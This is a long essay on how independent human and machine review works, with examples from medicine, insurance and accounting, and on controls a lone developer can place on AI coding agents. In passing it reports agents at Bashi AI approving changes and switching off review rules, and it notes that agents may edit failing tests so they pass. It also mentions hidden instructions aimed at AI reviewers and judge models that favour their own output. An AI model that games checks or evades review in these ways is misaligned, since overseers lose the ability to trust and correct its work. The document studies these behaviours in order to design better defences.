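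Omissions are harder to catch than errors such as a wrong drug name, because the doctor has to remember what is missing from the page. They were the most common fault in the California pilot, affecting 18% of the rated drafts. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies and likewise found that omissions accounted for most errors. The best evidence that human review can work comes from one of those studies, in which review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But older speech recognition mainly turns words into text, and its mistakes are often obvious. A modern scribe also selects what to leave out, and the remaining text reads smoothly, so its mistakes can be harder to notice.

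Doctors' accounts of their own checking vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes. About 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their notes. About 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The survey can't show whether the doctors who corrected few notes had simpler consultations, had a better scribe, or read less closely.

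Measuring how many errors doctors catch in AI-written notes requires planting errors and counting the ones they find. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, point out that evaluations of AI scribes have mostly measured time saved and burnout, although the case that scribes can be used safely assumes that doctors find the mistakes. They are especially worried about trainees, who learn to reason partly by writing notes themselves. They propose exercises in which trainees correct notes with planted errors, estimate how many they caught, and then see their actual score.

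### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
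|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen no reason to prefer the experts. When the suggestion was wrong, the experts did better than the other two groups but were still right less than half the time.

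The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably raised some scores in the first column. Measuring the harm would require knowing how well the same people read the same scans without a suggestion. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. Still, although they could see the original image throughout, their check was not independent because they had already seen an answer.

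### Signing in bulk

Some doctors sign off decisions too quickly to have examined them. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that, according to internal documents, doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment and flagged mismatches, and a doctor then signed off the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took about ten seconds.

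At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each. The doctors could not have opened the patients' files that quickly, although many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting software rather than AI, said it sped up payment for routine procedures, and argued that it denied nobody care because the check came after treatment. The last point is correct, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still receive the bill. Cigna's better argument is that a simple matching rule can be right without a doctor's help. If so, the honest course would be to defend the rule and publish its error rate, rather than rely on a doctor's signature, which suggests that somebody considered the patient's case.

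Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of one class action and allowed the rest to continue. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had reviewed the patients' insurance claims.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The order in which a reviewer sees things matters outside hospitals too, and a lone developer can change it with almost no effort. Before opening her agent's plan, Maya could write down how many accounts she expects it to delete and which customers must keep theirs. If she expects 150 and the plan lists 400, she has a discrepancy to explain. A doctor could do the same by noting the diagnosis, the dose and the follow-up before reading the scribe's draft. This is particularly useful for catching omissions, since an item on the doctor's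 list but not in the draft stands out. But if Maya has forgotten that some teachers never log in, her list will probably omit them too.

The workload problem also affects AI oversight. Nurses primed each other because the wards did not have time for independent checks, and developers approve permission prompts by the hundred for a similar reason. A two-person company that requires a full independent review of every change is likely to repeat the Sydney result of high compliance on paper and hardly any independent checks. It would do better to require these reviews only for changes that could do serious damage, and let people ask for one whenever they are unsure. Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar focus on high-risk drugs.

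How often the AI makes mistakes also affects whether review is worth the time. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each item and catches 35% of serious errors, the most that Biro's doctors could have managed on any of the four. If one item in 20 contains a serious error, the reviewer catches one for every 57 items, or about nine and a half hours of work. If one in 500 does, each catch takes about 1,430 items and 238 hours. Few people could stay alert that long, so the catch rate would probably fall too. As AI systems improve, reading everything becomes a worse use of a reviewer's time, even though the rare error may be just as harmful.

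Clinical expertise is harder to reproduce. Nurses and doctors have years of training and know what a normal dose looks like. A developer may approve code in a language they barely read, and their customer may know even less. Small software teams may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the clinical rates suggest.

A nurse can also check a draft or a dose against physical evidence that did not come from the colleague who drew up the syringe, such as the vial, the wristband and the patient. In a software project, everything the reviewer reads may come from one developer and one agent. But developers can test a change on a copy of the data first, which a nurse cannot do with a child's dose.

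Finally, a nurse or doctor who signs for a harmful mistake may have to answer to an employer, a professional regulator or a court. This liability does not guarantee a real check. The nurses Sutherland watched took their responsibility for medicines seriously and still primed one another. Liability can also teach people to pass decisions along. Doctors on those wards joked that writing "Doctor Informed" in the notes was a way of passing the buck, and the doctor who received the query would often ask the nurse what to do. But liability gives someone outside the ward the right to ask what the signer looked at. Nobody has that right over a developer who approves changes to their own product unless a contract or a law provides for it.

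## Checks by outside people, and records and limits the operator cannot change

A developer who works alone can still give someone outside the business the right to read the records, ask questions or refuse a change. Accountants have long had to rely on compensating controls like these to make up for a missing colleague, because many public offices employ a single bookkeeper and many accounting firms consist of a single accountant.

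Most of these substitutes act late. The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls*, guidance for the university's own departments, describes them as a last resort because they typically come after a transaction is complete, when correcting an error takes more work than preventing it. The university therefore expects a compensating control to serve the same purpose as the rule it replaces, give similar assurance, and go further than that rule. GAO also puts prevention first, and says federal managers who cannot prevent a serious problem should look for it sooner and more thoroughly. If Maya replaces a colleague's review before each merge with her own quick look at last month's changes, she falls well short of both standards.

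### What makes a check independent

The independence of an outside check depends on who chooses the checker, who pays, what the checker can see, and who can overrule the result. Maya's check would not be independent in any of these ways if she paid a friend to look only at the changes she chose to send, then ignored any objections.

It matters who chooses and pays the reviewer, because a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be agreeable. Maya can weaken that reason by agreeing on a fixed fee and term in advance, or by letting one of her larger customers pick the reviewer.

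The reviewer's access is easier to arrange and probably matters more. Someone who reads only what Maya forwards cannot find a change she left out, whether she forgot it or hid it. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments, suggests having the bank send its statements directly to the person who oversees the clerk. Maya could similarly give her reviewer read access to the whole project, so that the list of changes comes from GitHub and not from her.

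If Maya can ignore her reviewer's objections, the reviewer is only an adviser. The reviewer can block a change only if some step, such as releasing it, needs an account or key that Maya does not have.

Written evidence of a review does not establish who made the judgment. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *How can you support segregation of duties with limited staff* asks state departments for at least one other reviewer and a record of the review. Bashi AI had a record of 71 approvals, but nobody can say whose judgment they represented.

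### One clerk and an overseer

The Washington guide includes a plan for an accounting department with only one employee. That employee does nearly all the work, and an overseer handles the steps that release money or confirm where it went.

| Task | Clerk | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Money coming in | Collects payments and takes them to the bank | Compares the receipts with the bank's record of each deposit |
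| Money going out | Processes invoices and prepares checks | Reads the supporting documents, then signs and mails the checks |
| Bank account | Prepares the reconciliation, which compares the office's books with the bank's | Reviews it and watches the account directly |
| Ledger | Makes the entries | Approves them |

Signing checks lets the overseer stop a theft before any money leaves, while comparing deposits can only reveal a theft that has already happened. A lone developer could divide work with an outsider in the same way, and save the outsider's limited time for the steps that are hardest to reverse.

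Every version of this plan in the guide includes at least one person to oversee the clerk. In a one-person department, that person can be an elected official, a contractor or someone from a nearby government. The Office of the Washington State Auditor also warns small governments not to rely on the annual audit to find fraud.

Small offices that lack a second person to check their accounts sometimes trade that work with another office. The University of Florida mentions two small units that swapped reconciliation duties. Neither had to hire anybody, and each got a checker who knew the work and had no access to its money. The university does not say how many errors the swap caught.

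Maya could make the same trade with someone who runs a booking service for sports clubs. That person would have to understand what can go wrong, as the Washington guide requires of any overseer, and might well ask about customers who pay by the year. In a direct swap, each reviewer might go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment. Three lone developers could avoid this by reviewing in a ring, so that nobody reviews their own reviewer.

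The guide also recommends compulsory annual leave for finance staff, with a colleague doing their work while they are away. A stand-in who ran Maya's service for a week would have to use her instructions, backups and customer list, and would probably find that some no longer worked.

### Accounting firms with one accountant

Auditors use the term "self-review threat" for the danger that people will not look hard for faults in their own earlier work. According to CPABC's *Completed Engagement Monitoring per CSQM for Sole Practitioners*, guidance from the professional body in British Columbia, Canadian standards require an accounting firm to regularly inspect at least one completed job for each partner, and they address this threat by barring anyone who worked on the job from inspecting it. They also bar the quality reviewer, whom firms appoint to check certain jobs, presumably because that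 person has already formed a view of the work.

An accountant who practises alone has worked on every job and so cannot inspect any of them. Sole practitioners usually engage an outside accountant instead, and they commonly inspect each other's files. Each must make sure that the other is competent. CPABC also sends its own reviewers to firms, so two friendly practitioners cannot count on being each other's only reviewers.

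In the United States, accounting firms must monitor their own quality procedures and undergo outside review. The Journal of Accountancy's *How to monitor a firm's system of quality management* notes that many sole practitioners check every item, because with five clients doing so is easier than designing a sample. They must keep their notes long enough for an outside reviewer to assess them.

That outside review is called peer review. About 17,700 firms belong to the program run by AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and each is reviewed every three years, according to AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight* (2025). Accountants from other firms read a selection of the firm's work. Of the reviews that covered a firm's whole quality system from 2022 to 2024, 82% ended in a pass, 12% in a pass with deficiencies, and 6% in a fail.

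An accounting firm pays for its own peer review, as The CPA Journal's *Is Peer Review Having a Mid-Life Crisis* (2021) points out, but it cannot overrule the result. A committee decides whether to accept the review and can require corrective action. Peer review examines work that has already been issued, but in 2024 committees also required 332 outside checks of firms' work before it was issued, so that problems could be caught first.

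### How often peer reviewers catch bad work

The AICPA tests its reviewers by having experts recheck some of the files they reviewed. Reviewers learn that a file is in the test only after they have submitted their conclusions. The files come from types of work that every review has to cover, mostly audits of employee benefit plans and of organizations that spend public money.

In the randomly selected files from 2015 to 2024, the experts found 252 jobs that materially broke professional standards. The peer reviewers had identified 164 of them, or 65%. The yearly detection rate ranged from 50% in 2016 to 80% in 2019, and was 63% in the incomplete 2024 sample. AICPA credits its training and oversight with improving reviewers' performance, although the rate has been below 80% every year since 2019. The experts may have missed faults too, so the true rate could be lower.

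Few other professions have measured their second checks this well, and 65% is respectable next to the rates for nurses and doctors in the clinical studies. It is harder to show that peer review improves the original work. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Assessing the Quality of Employee Benefit Plan Audits* (2015) concluded that peer review had not improved benefit plan audits. The department's *Audit Quality Study* (2023) found serious deficiencies in 30% of such audits, down from 39%. MassCPAs' *DOL's Employee Benefits Audit Quality Study* reports no apparent connection between a firm's peer review rating and the quality of these audits.

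The missing connection does not prove that peer review is useless, because a rating covers a firm's whole practice and may be almost three years old, while the department looked at one kind of audit. But a customer should not treat a good rating as evidence about a particular job.

Experience was a much better guide. In the 2015 study, 76% of audits were deficient among the accountants who did the fewest benefit plan audits, compared with 12% among the firms that did the most. The AICPA made the same point about firms that do fewer than six a year, in a reply quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *DOL report points out deficiencies in employee benefit plan audits*. Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, so practice may not explain the whole gap. Still, an ordinary game developer who has run subscription businesses for years would probably be a better reviewer for Maya than a brilliant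 one who hasn't.

In the United States, auditors of listed companies, whose audits have the most at stake, regulated themselves through peer review until 2002, when a separate oversight board took over (Löhlein, 2016, *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*).

The pool of accounting peer reviewers is also shrinking, and nearly half of the busiest reviewers are over 60, according to AICPA's draft strategy for 2027–2030, reproduced in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026). Lone developers have no such pool and must find their own reviewers one at a time.

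### Reading 20 changes out of 200

An outsider rarely has time to read everything. Suppose Maya merges 200 changes in a quarter and her reviewer reads 20 of them, chosen at random, after their release. At half an hour each, the review takes 10 hours instead of 100.

If one of the 200 is bad, it has a 10% chance of being among the 20. The reviewer also has to recognize the fault. If the reviewer does so 65% of the time, as the peer reviewers did, the chance of catching it is 0.10 × 0.65, or 6.5%.

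If ten are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one is much higher. The sample misses all ten with probability

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

so it includes at least one about 66% of the time. Multiplying by 0.65 gives 43%, which is a little too low, because some samples contain two or three bad changes and the reviewer has a chance with each. If those chances are independent, the correct figure is 49%.

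| Bad changes among the 200 | Sample contains at least one | Reviewer catches at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 66% | 49% |
| 20 | 89% | 75% |

Sampling therefore works reasonably well for finding mistakes an agent makes repeatedly, but it will nearly always miss an isolated one. If Maya's agent regularly leaves out a security check, a reviewer will probably notice within a quarter or two and can then search the other changes for the same fault.

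A targeted sample works better if the reviewer knows where the danger is. Say 12 of the 200 changes touch customer records. The reviewer could read all 12 and pick the other eight at random from the remaining 188. The reviewer would then have a 65% chance of catching a single bad change to customer records, up from 6.5%, but only about a 4% chance of even reading a single bad change elsewhere. The reviewer should select the changes from GitHub's full list, because Maya could leave out changes she didn't want reviewed if she picked the sample.

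Sampling changes after release cannot prevent the harm from a single action that nobody can reverse. If Maya's agent permanently deletes the teachers' accounts and she has no backup, a reviewer who finds the mistake three weeks later can only explain what happened, even if they read all 200 changes. The same applies to a payment to a thief, a leaked password file or an email to every customer. Actions like these need a check beforehand or a limit on the damage they can do.

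### Accounts and approval rights

Technical measures can provide part of that limit. The simplest is to give each agent its own account, with only the permissions its job requires. This prevents an agent from approving changes in Maya's name or switching off her review rule, as agents did at Bashi AI, and makes it possible to tell afterwards which actions were the agent's. Setup takes some time, and Maya has to do the administrative jobs herself. She can also undo the separation in a minute by logging the agent in as herself, which is tempting when a permission error interrupts the work.

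Giving an agent a separate account does not stop it from approving changes. On GitHub, as Manji explains, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so the restriction has to come from the rule that counts approvals. A team can keep a file of "code owners" that lists only people, and require an approval from one of them. Agents can still comment, but their approvals do not count. Another setting requires approval from someone other than the person who last added code, so no one can add a change after the review without another person approving it.

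For a lone developer, these settings catch some of the agent's mistakes. If Maya's agent opens a pull request from its own account, GitHub will probably count her approval, since she is not the recorded author and the rule against approving work you requested applies to GitHub's own Copilot agent. She then has to look at each change, which adds some delay. But nobody checks what she asked the agent to do, and as administrator she can edit the file or remove the review requirement.

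### Logs that somebody else holds

A log can convince other people only if Maya puts a copy where she cannot change or delete it. Her systems could automatically send one to a party that will not delete it at her request, such as her reviewer or a storage company bound by contract to refuse. The copy should go directly to that party, as the bank statement goes straight to the overseer.

Such a log provides evidence that a lone developer otherwise lacks. It can also deter abuse if somebody reads it. Storing it costs little, but a full record of the agent's work may compromise privacy because it could contain children's names and their parents' phone numbers. Maya could send a record of which commands ran and when, without the data they returned.

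Maya can stop sending new entries but cannot remove old ones. If the other party expects a file every night, it will ask why one is missing. The log is still only as accurate as the programs that write it, and an outside copy of Bashi AI's change log would have contained the same four false passes. Manji adds that a record of human decisions means little if an agent can write it, and suggests taking the record from a channel that agents cannot use.

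### Waiting before a second look

Maya can also reread a change the next day, which may catch a careless edit but probably not a misunderstanding. If she misses 30% of faults on each reading, as before, and we guess that the correlation between her two readings is 0.8, the second reading would catch about four of every 30 faults that she missed on the first. This delays every change by a day, including urgent repairs, and she can skip the second reading whenever she likes.

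A delay is much more useful when it gives other people time to object. Maya's feature could hide inactive accounts for 30 days before deleting them, and email each owner when it hides the account. The teachers who pay by the year would find out, either from the email or when their pupils' booking links stopped working, and Maya could restore their accounts. The Washington guide suggests something similar for offices where one clerk both handles payments and adjusts customers' accounts. Someone else sends customers a statement and asks them to call management with any questions. Customers can check their own accounts well because they know things that neither the clerk nor the overseer does.

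### Caps on money and access

A cap limits how much an agent can do, whatever its reasons. The Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests asking the bank to limit how much any one employee can wire, and giving staff read-only access to records wherever that is enough. Maya could give her agent a prepaid card and let it read her database but not delete from it.

Where the agent needs to delete, she could cap it at ten deletions a day. In the earlier example, the agent was about to delete 400 accounts, 60 of which had a paid subscription. If it deleted them in random order, the first ten would have about an 81% chance of including at least one paying teacher, who might complain that day, while 390 accounts were still intact. Without a cap, all 60 would lose their accounts in a few seconds.

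Caps apply to good and bad actions alike, so they also slow down legitimate work. They protect against a stolen agent login as well as a mistaken agent, provided the agent cannot raise its own limit. Maya can raise it, but if the bank holds the limit, she has to ask the bank, which gives her time to reconsider. She should also cap the total across all her agents, since ten agents with a $100 limit each can spend $1,000.

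### A key that somebody else keeps

All the measures so far leave Maya able to do harm alone, at least until somebody notices. She cannot take a harmful step alone if it requires something she does not have. For example, her hosting company might let her arrange that only a trusted person can delete backups, so that neither she nor anyone who steals her password can erase them.

The holder might be ill or on a plane when the permission is needed. Under the earlier staffing formula, a rule that requires two people needs three to allow for one absence. Cryptographers can divide a key into three parts so that any two recover it. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three people receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point is consistent with every possible height.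 Real systems use a form of arithmetic that keeps this property.

A split key can stop a dishonest owner as well as a mistaken one, if the other holders ask what the key is for instead of sending their parts whenever Maya texts. Maya could also keep a copy of the key after using it once, or get around the lock. If she owns the hosting account, she may be able to close it and delete the backups with it. To prevent that, the other person has to control the account that contains the backups, and be trusted not to lose or misuse it.

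This is a lot of work for a booking service and makes sense for only a few actions. Releasing a correction to a help page, for example, should not require two people and a graph.

### The Bashi AI checklist

Manji ends the Bashi AI study with eight recommendations for teams whose agents work through a code-hosting site. The company had one in place during the study and had tried another once. The rest are proposals, although Manji plans to adopt the first four before an auditor tests the company's controls.

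| Recommendation | Tried at Bashi AI? | For someone working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give each agent role its own account, count only approvals from people, and let only people change the rules | No | Restrains the agents but not the owner |
| 2. Have someone other than the last person to add code approve it | No | Works when the agent added the code |
| 3. Record which agent session wrote each review and carried out each merge | No | Possible |
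| 4. Decide which branches the rules cover | No | Possible |
| 5. Make merge tools read the required test's own result for the exact version | Yes | Possible |
| 6. Regularly recheck past merges against the site's records | Once, for the study | Better if an outsider does it |
| 7. Log every change to the rules, with who made it and why | No | Useful if someone else holds a copy |
| 8. Periodically ask reviewers what they read and what they rely on | No | Needs a reviewer |

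The fifth item comes from the company's experience of rewriting its merge script after the four false passes. The sixth may give a small firm the most benefit for the effort. Manji's check of 786 pull requests needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a swap partner could run it every month with a read-only account. The check would show whether anyone had merged a change without an approval or a passing test.

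### A minimal set for one person and for three

The number of these checks worth using depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Each row adds to the checks in the row above it.

| If a mistake could | One person | Three people |
|---|---|---|
| Annoy people, but is easy to reverse | Separate agent account, automated tests, a backup that works, and a second look the next day | A colleague approves each change, and agents' approvals do not count |
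| Cost customers money or data | Caps on the agent, a log copy held elsewhere, and an outsider who reads risky changes before release and samples the rest | A third colleague controls the rules, and reviewers of risky changes write down what they expect before they look; caps and an outside log copy as for one person |
| Do serious harm that nobody can reverse | An outsider with relevant experience has to approve first, and holds a permission or key that the owner lacks | Any two of the three hold the key between them, and an outsider with relevant experience checks the plan first |

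A lone developer who cannot find an outsider for the bottom row should not take the action, or should find a reversible way to do it, even if that means turning down work. This is stricter than the EU's AI Act is for most high-risk systems, but the Washington guide is equally strict about a clerk who handles a town's water bills.

Three people can cover most of the middle row by dividing the work as Ana, Ben and Chloe do in the earlier plan. When one is away, the other two would need to postpone risky changes or borrow a reviewer. Because the three would still share an office and an income, an outsider should also read a sample of their work occasionally.

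Maya's feature starts in the bottom row because it permanently deletes customers' data. With a 30-day delay, a notice to each owner and a backup, it moves up to the middle row, and her swap partner can review it in about half an hour. If the partner also overlooks the teachers who pay yearly, 60 of them will get an email saying their accounts are about to close, and some will reply.

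## Automated reviewers: how independent a second machine is

Maya's swap partner has perhaps half an hour for a risky change. On an ordinary day, her second reader will be an AI model, because it can read every change within minutes and for very little money. How much its review adds depends on whether it shares information, training, instructions or an owner with the coding agent that wrote the change.

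| Reviewer | Information | Training | Instructions | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the coding agent wrote | Same as the agent's | Same model wrote them | Same request | Maya |
| Tests or proofs based on an outside source | Separate | None | Fixed in advance | Maya |
| New session of the same model | Whatever Maya shows it | Same | Maya writes them | Maya |
| Model from another developer | Whatever Maya shows it | Different company, overlapping material | Maya writes them | Maya |

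### Tests and proof checkers

An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. It applies the same comparison every time, and no clever explanation can change whether the program passes. Its weak point is the expected result, which somebody had to choose.

In Maya's database, teachers who have never logged in have no login date. Suppose Copilot takes a missing date to mean that the account is inactive, and writes code that deletes such accounts. It then writes a test that creates an account with no date, runs the code, and confirms that the account is gone. The test passes, but correct code would keep the account and fail the test. Copilot based the code and the test on the same misreading of the request, so the test shows only that the code does what Copilot intended. More tests written the same way would not reveal the mistake. Yet *3100 Opinions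 on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points to several studies in which people judged code by whether it looked plausible or passed its tests.

A test can catch this mistake if the expected result comes from somewhere else, such as the payment company's list of subscribers. Even Copilot can write the test, because it only has to check that everyone on that list has an account after any clean-up job. Maya should keep the test where the agent cannot edit it, or the agent may make a failing test pass by changing the expected result.

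A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof that some code meets a written specification. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input the specification allows. Nobody has to trust an AI model that writes the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. But the checker cannot judge whether the specification is right. If Maya's specification is to delete every account without a login in the past two years, a valid proof would guarantee that the code also deletes the accounts of customers who pay yearly but haven't logged in during that time.

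### How often models make the same mistakes

Unlike a proof checker, an AI reviewer can question the specification itself. It is less likely to do so if it tends to miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

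Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

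Those models are now old, but the pattern has lasted. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.56. In a wider set of six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

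The joint-miss formula turns such a correlation into faults. If two checkers each miss 30% of faults and ρ is 0.56, the share that both miss is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.56 × 0.21 ≈ 0.21

The second model therefore stops about 9 of the 30 faults that the first let through, compared with 21 if their errors were unrelated. The colleague who approves 80% of changes unread would stop about 4. Given the uncertainty in the measured correlation, the second model could stop anywhere from 7 to 12. This estimate is also only a rough guide to code review, because the correlation was measured on picking the better of two responses, which is a different task from finding a fault.

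Adding more models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Adding a different kind of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", another type of AI judge.

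Weaker models make different mistakes from leading ones. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight models, which judged 66% of the pairs correctly, compared with 89% for the six leading models. The correlation between a leading model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07. The formula shows how much accuracy we give up for that independence. Suppose the first judge is a leading model that gets 11 of 100 pairs wrong.

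| Second judge | Of the first judge's 11 errors, it gets right | Of the first judge's 89 correct answers, it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (ρ = 0.44) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| A small open-weight model (ρ = 0.07) | 6.2 | 29.2 |

The small model exposes slightly more errors, but Maya would have to check 35 disagreements instead of 11 to find them. She would probably stop well before the end.

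### Do models favor their own work?

A model that reviews its own work may also favor it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to prefer their own summaries when comparing summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could also tell its summaries from those written by people or other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, the models' preference for it grew along with their ability to recognize it.

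Much of this favoritism may arise because a model that cannot answer a question may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and so chooses its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often preferred that answer too. This accounted for an average of 89.6% of the favoritism measured in earlier experiments, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the models tested were older.

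A model that favors its own code may be responding to the code's style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's about 64% of the time. But Claude also tended to choose the better-documented solution when it had written neither. Once the researchers gave all the code the same style, no model showed a significant preference for its own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), however, found that models favored their own work on a coding benchmark, and more strongly when they recognized it as their own.

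Favoritism is probably a smaller problem for Maya than shared mistakes. In most of these experiments, a model chose between two texts, whereas her reviewer looks for faults in a single change. The finding about style is more worrying, because coding agents write tidy, well-documented code whether or not it is correct.

### The same model or another developer's

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared adding a second review by the same model with adding one by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. One review by Claude in a new session plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 42.7%.

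This result may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit of using a second developer's model. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that chance could explain. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude because the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on shared words, and many of Claude's reviews were in English while the work was in Korean. Song also could not check the records of Claude's sessions against its original output.

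The two models' misses were still related. Claude missed 94 errors in its first set of reviews, and GPT-5.4 found 29 of them and missed the other 65. It would have found about 40 if their misses had been unrelated, so the correlation was about 0.31. That is lower than the 0.56 among the newer judges, though the models and the task were different.

A new session of the same model seems to add little by itself. Song scored reviewers on the errors they found, with a penalty for false alarms. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the work, which is not a significant difference. Asking for another review in that conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

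Which model writes and which reviews can matter more than whether the two are different. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave two models 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and the reviewer read it without running it and returned either the same program or a corrected one. The study then checked the final program against the benchmark's hidden tests, which neither model had written.

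| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude's review fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed solutions and broke five working ones. GPT-5.5's review fixed three of Claude's failed solutions and broke 13 working ones. Even the best mixed pair did slightly worse than Claude working alone, at about twice the cost per problem. Even when a reviewer only comments, a developer who accepts every comment can break a working program.

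Chance also affects which defects a reviewer finds, so a second reviewer may catch some that the first would have caught on another try. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared several ways of reviewing eight programs with planted defects and found no significant difference among them. Two setups began with identical prompts, but in the first round one found the defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20 of 24.

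Maya could reasonably choose the strongest reviewer she can afford and, among equally strong ones, prefer one from a different developer. The information she gives it probably matters at least as much. If it sees only her request and the code, it will check the code against a mistaken request. She should also give it the structure of her database and a summary of the accounts the job would delete, so it has a chance to notice the paid subscriptions.

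### The case for replacing human reviewers

One possible response to poor human review is to have machines do it instead. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that they should for most changes. It draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

Monperrus starts from the claim that agents can now do all the jobs of code review, which are finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. He cites agents' rapid progress at fixing reported problems in real software, and studies in which AI review comments were about as good as people's. But fixing a reported problem is easier than noticing an unreported one. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites research in which reviewers found more minor issues with AI help, but no greater number of serious ones.

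The next claim is that having agents write code while people review it is a dead end, because people cannot keep up with the volume and they approve code that looks right and passes its tests. The experience of the 802 developers whose company doubled its output with AI supports much of this. It shows that human review is getting thinner, but not that machine review is good enough to replace it.

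Monperrus then compares costs. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews, while an agent's review is nearly free, and defects that only a person would catch are becoming rarer. The argument depends heavily on this last claim, but Monperrus gives no count of such defects. They may well be getting rarer as models improve, but if those that remain are mostly misunderstandings about what customers need, they could be among the most expensive.

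Monperrus concludes from these premises that an independent agent should review agent-written code, and that people should step in only when the agent is unsure or the change exceeds a set risk threshold.

Shared blind spots are the most serious difficulty. Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write, and proposes specialized security reviewers. For missed defects in general, Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to agree, preferably agents built on different models. The measured correlations suggest that their agreement would be much weaker evidence than the number of agents implies. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code, a problem Monperrus acknowledges nobody has fully solved.

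Critics also ask who is responsible for a change that no person approved. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in planning and in monitoring after release, and keeps human approval where the law requires a named person. The objection is stronger for a company, where everyone can blame someone else for an automatic approval, than for Maya, who is responsible for her product whoever reviews it.

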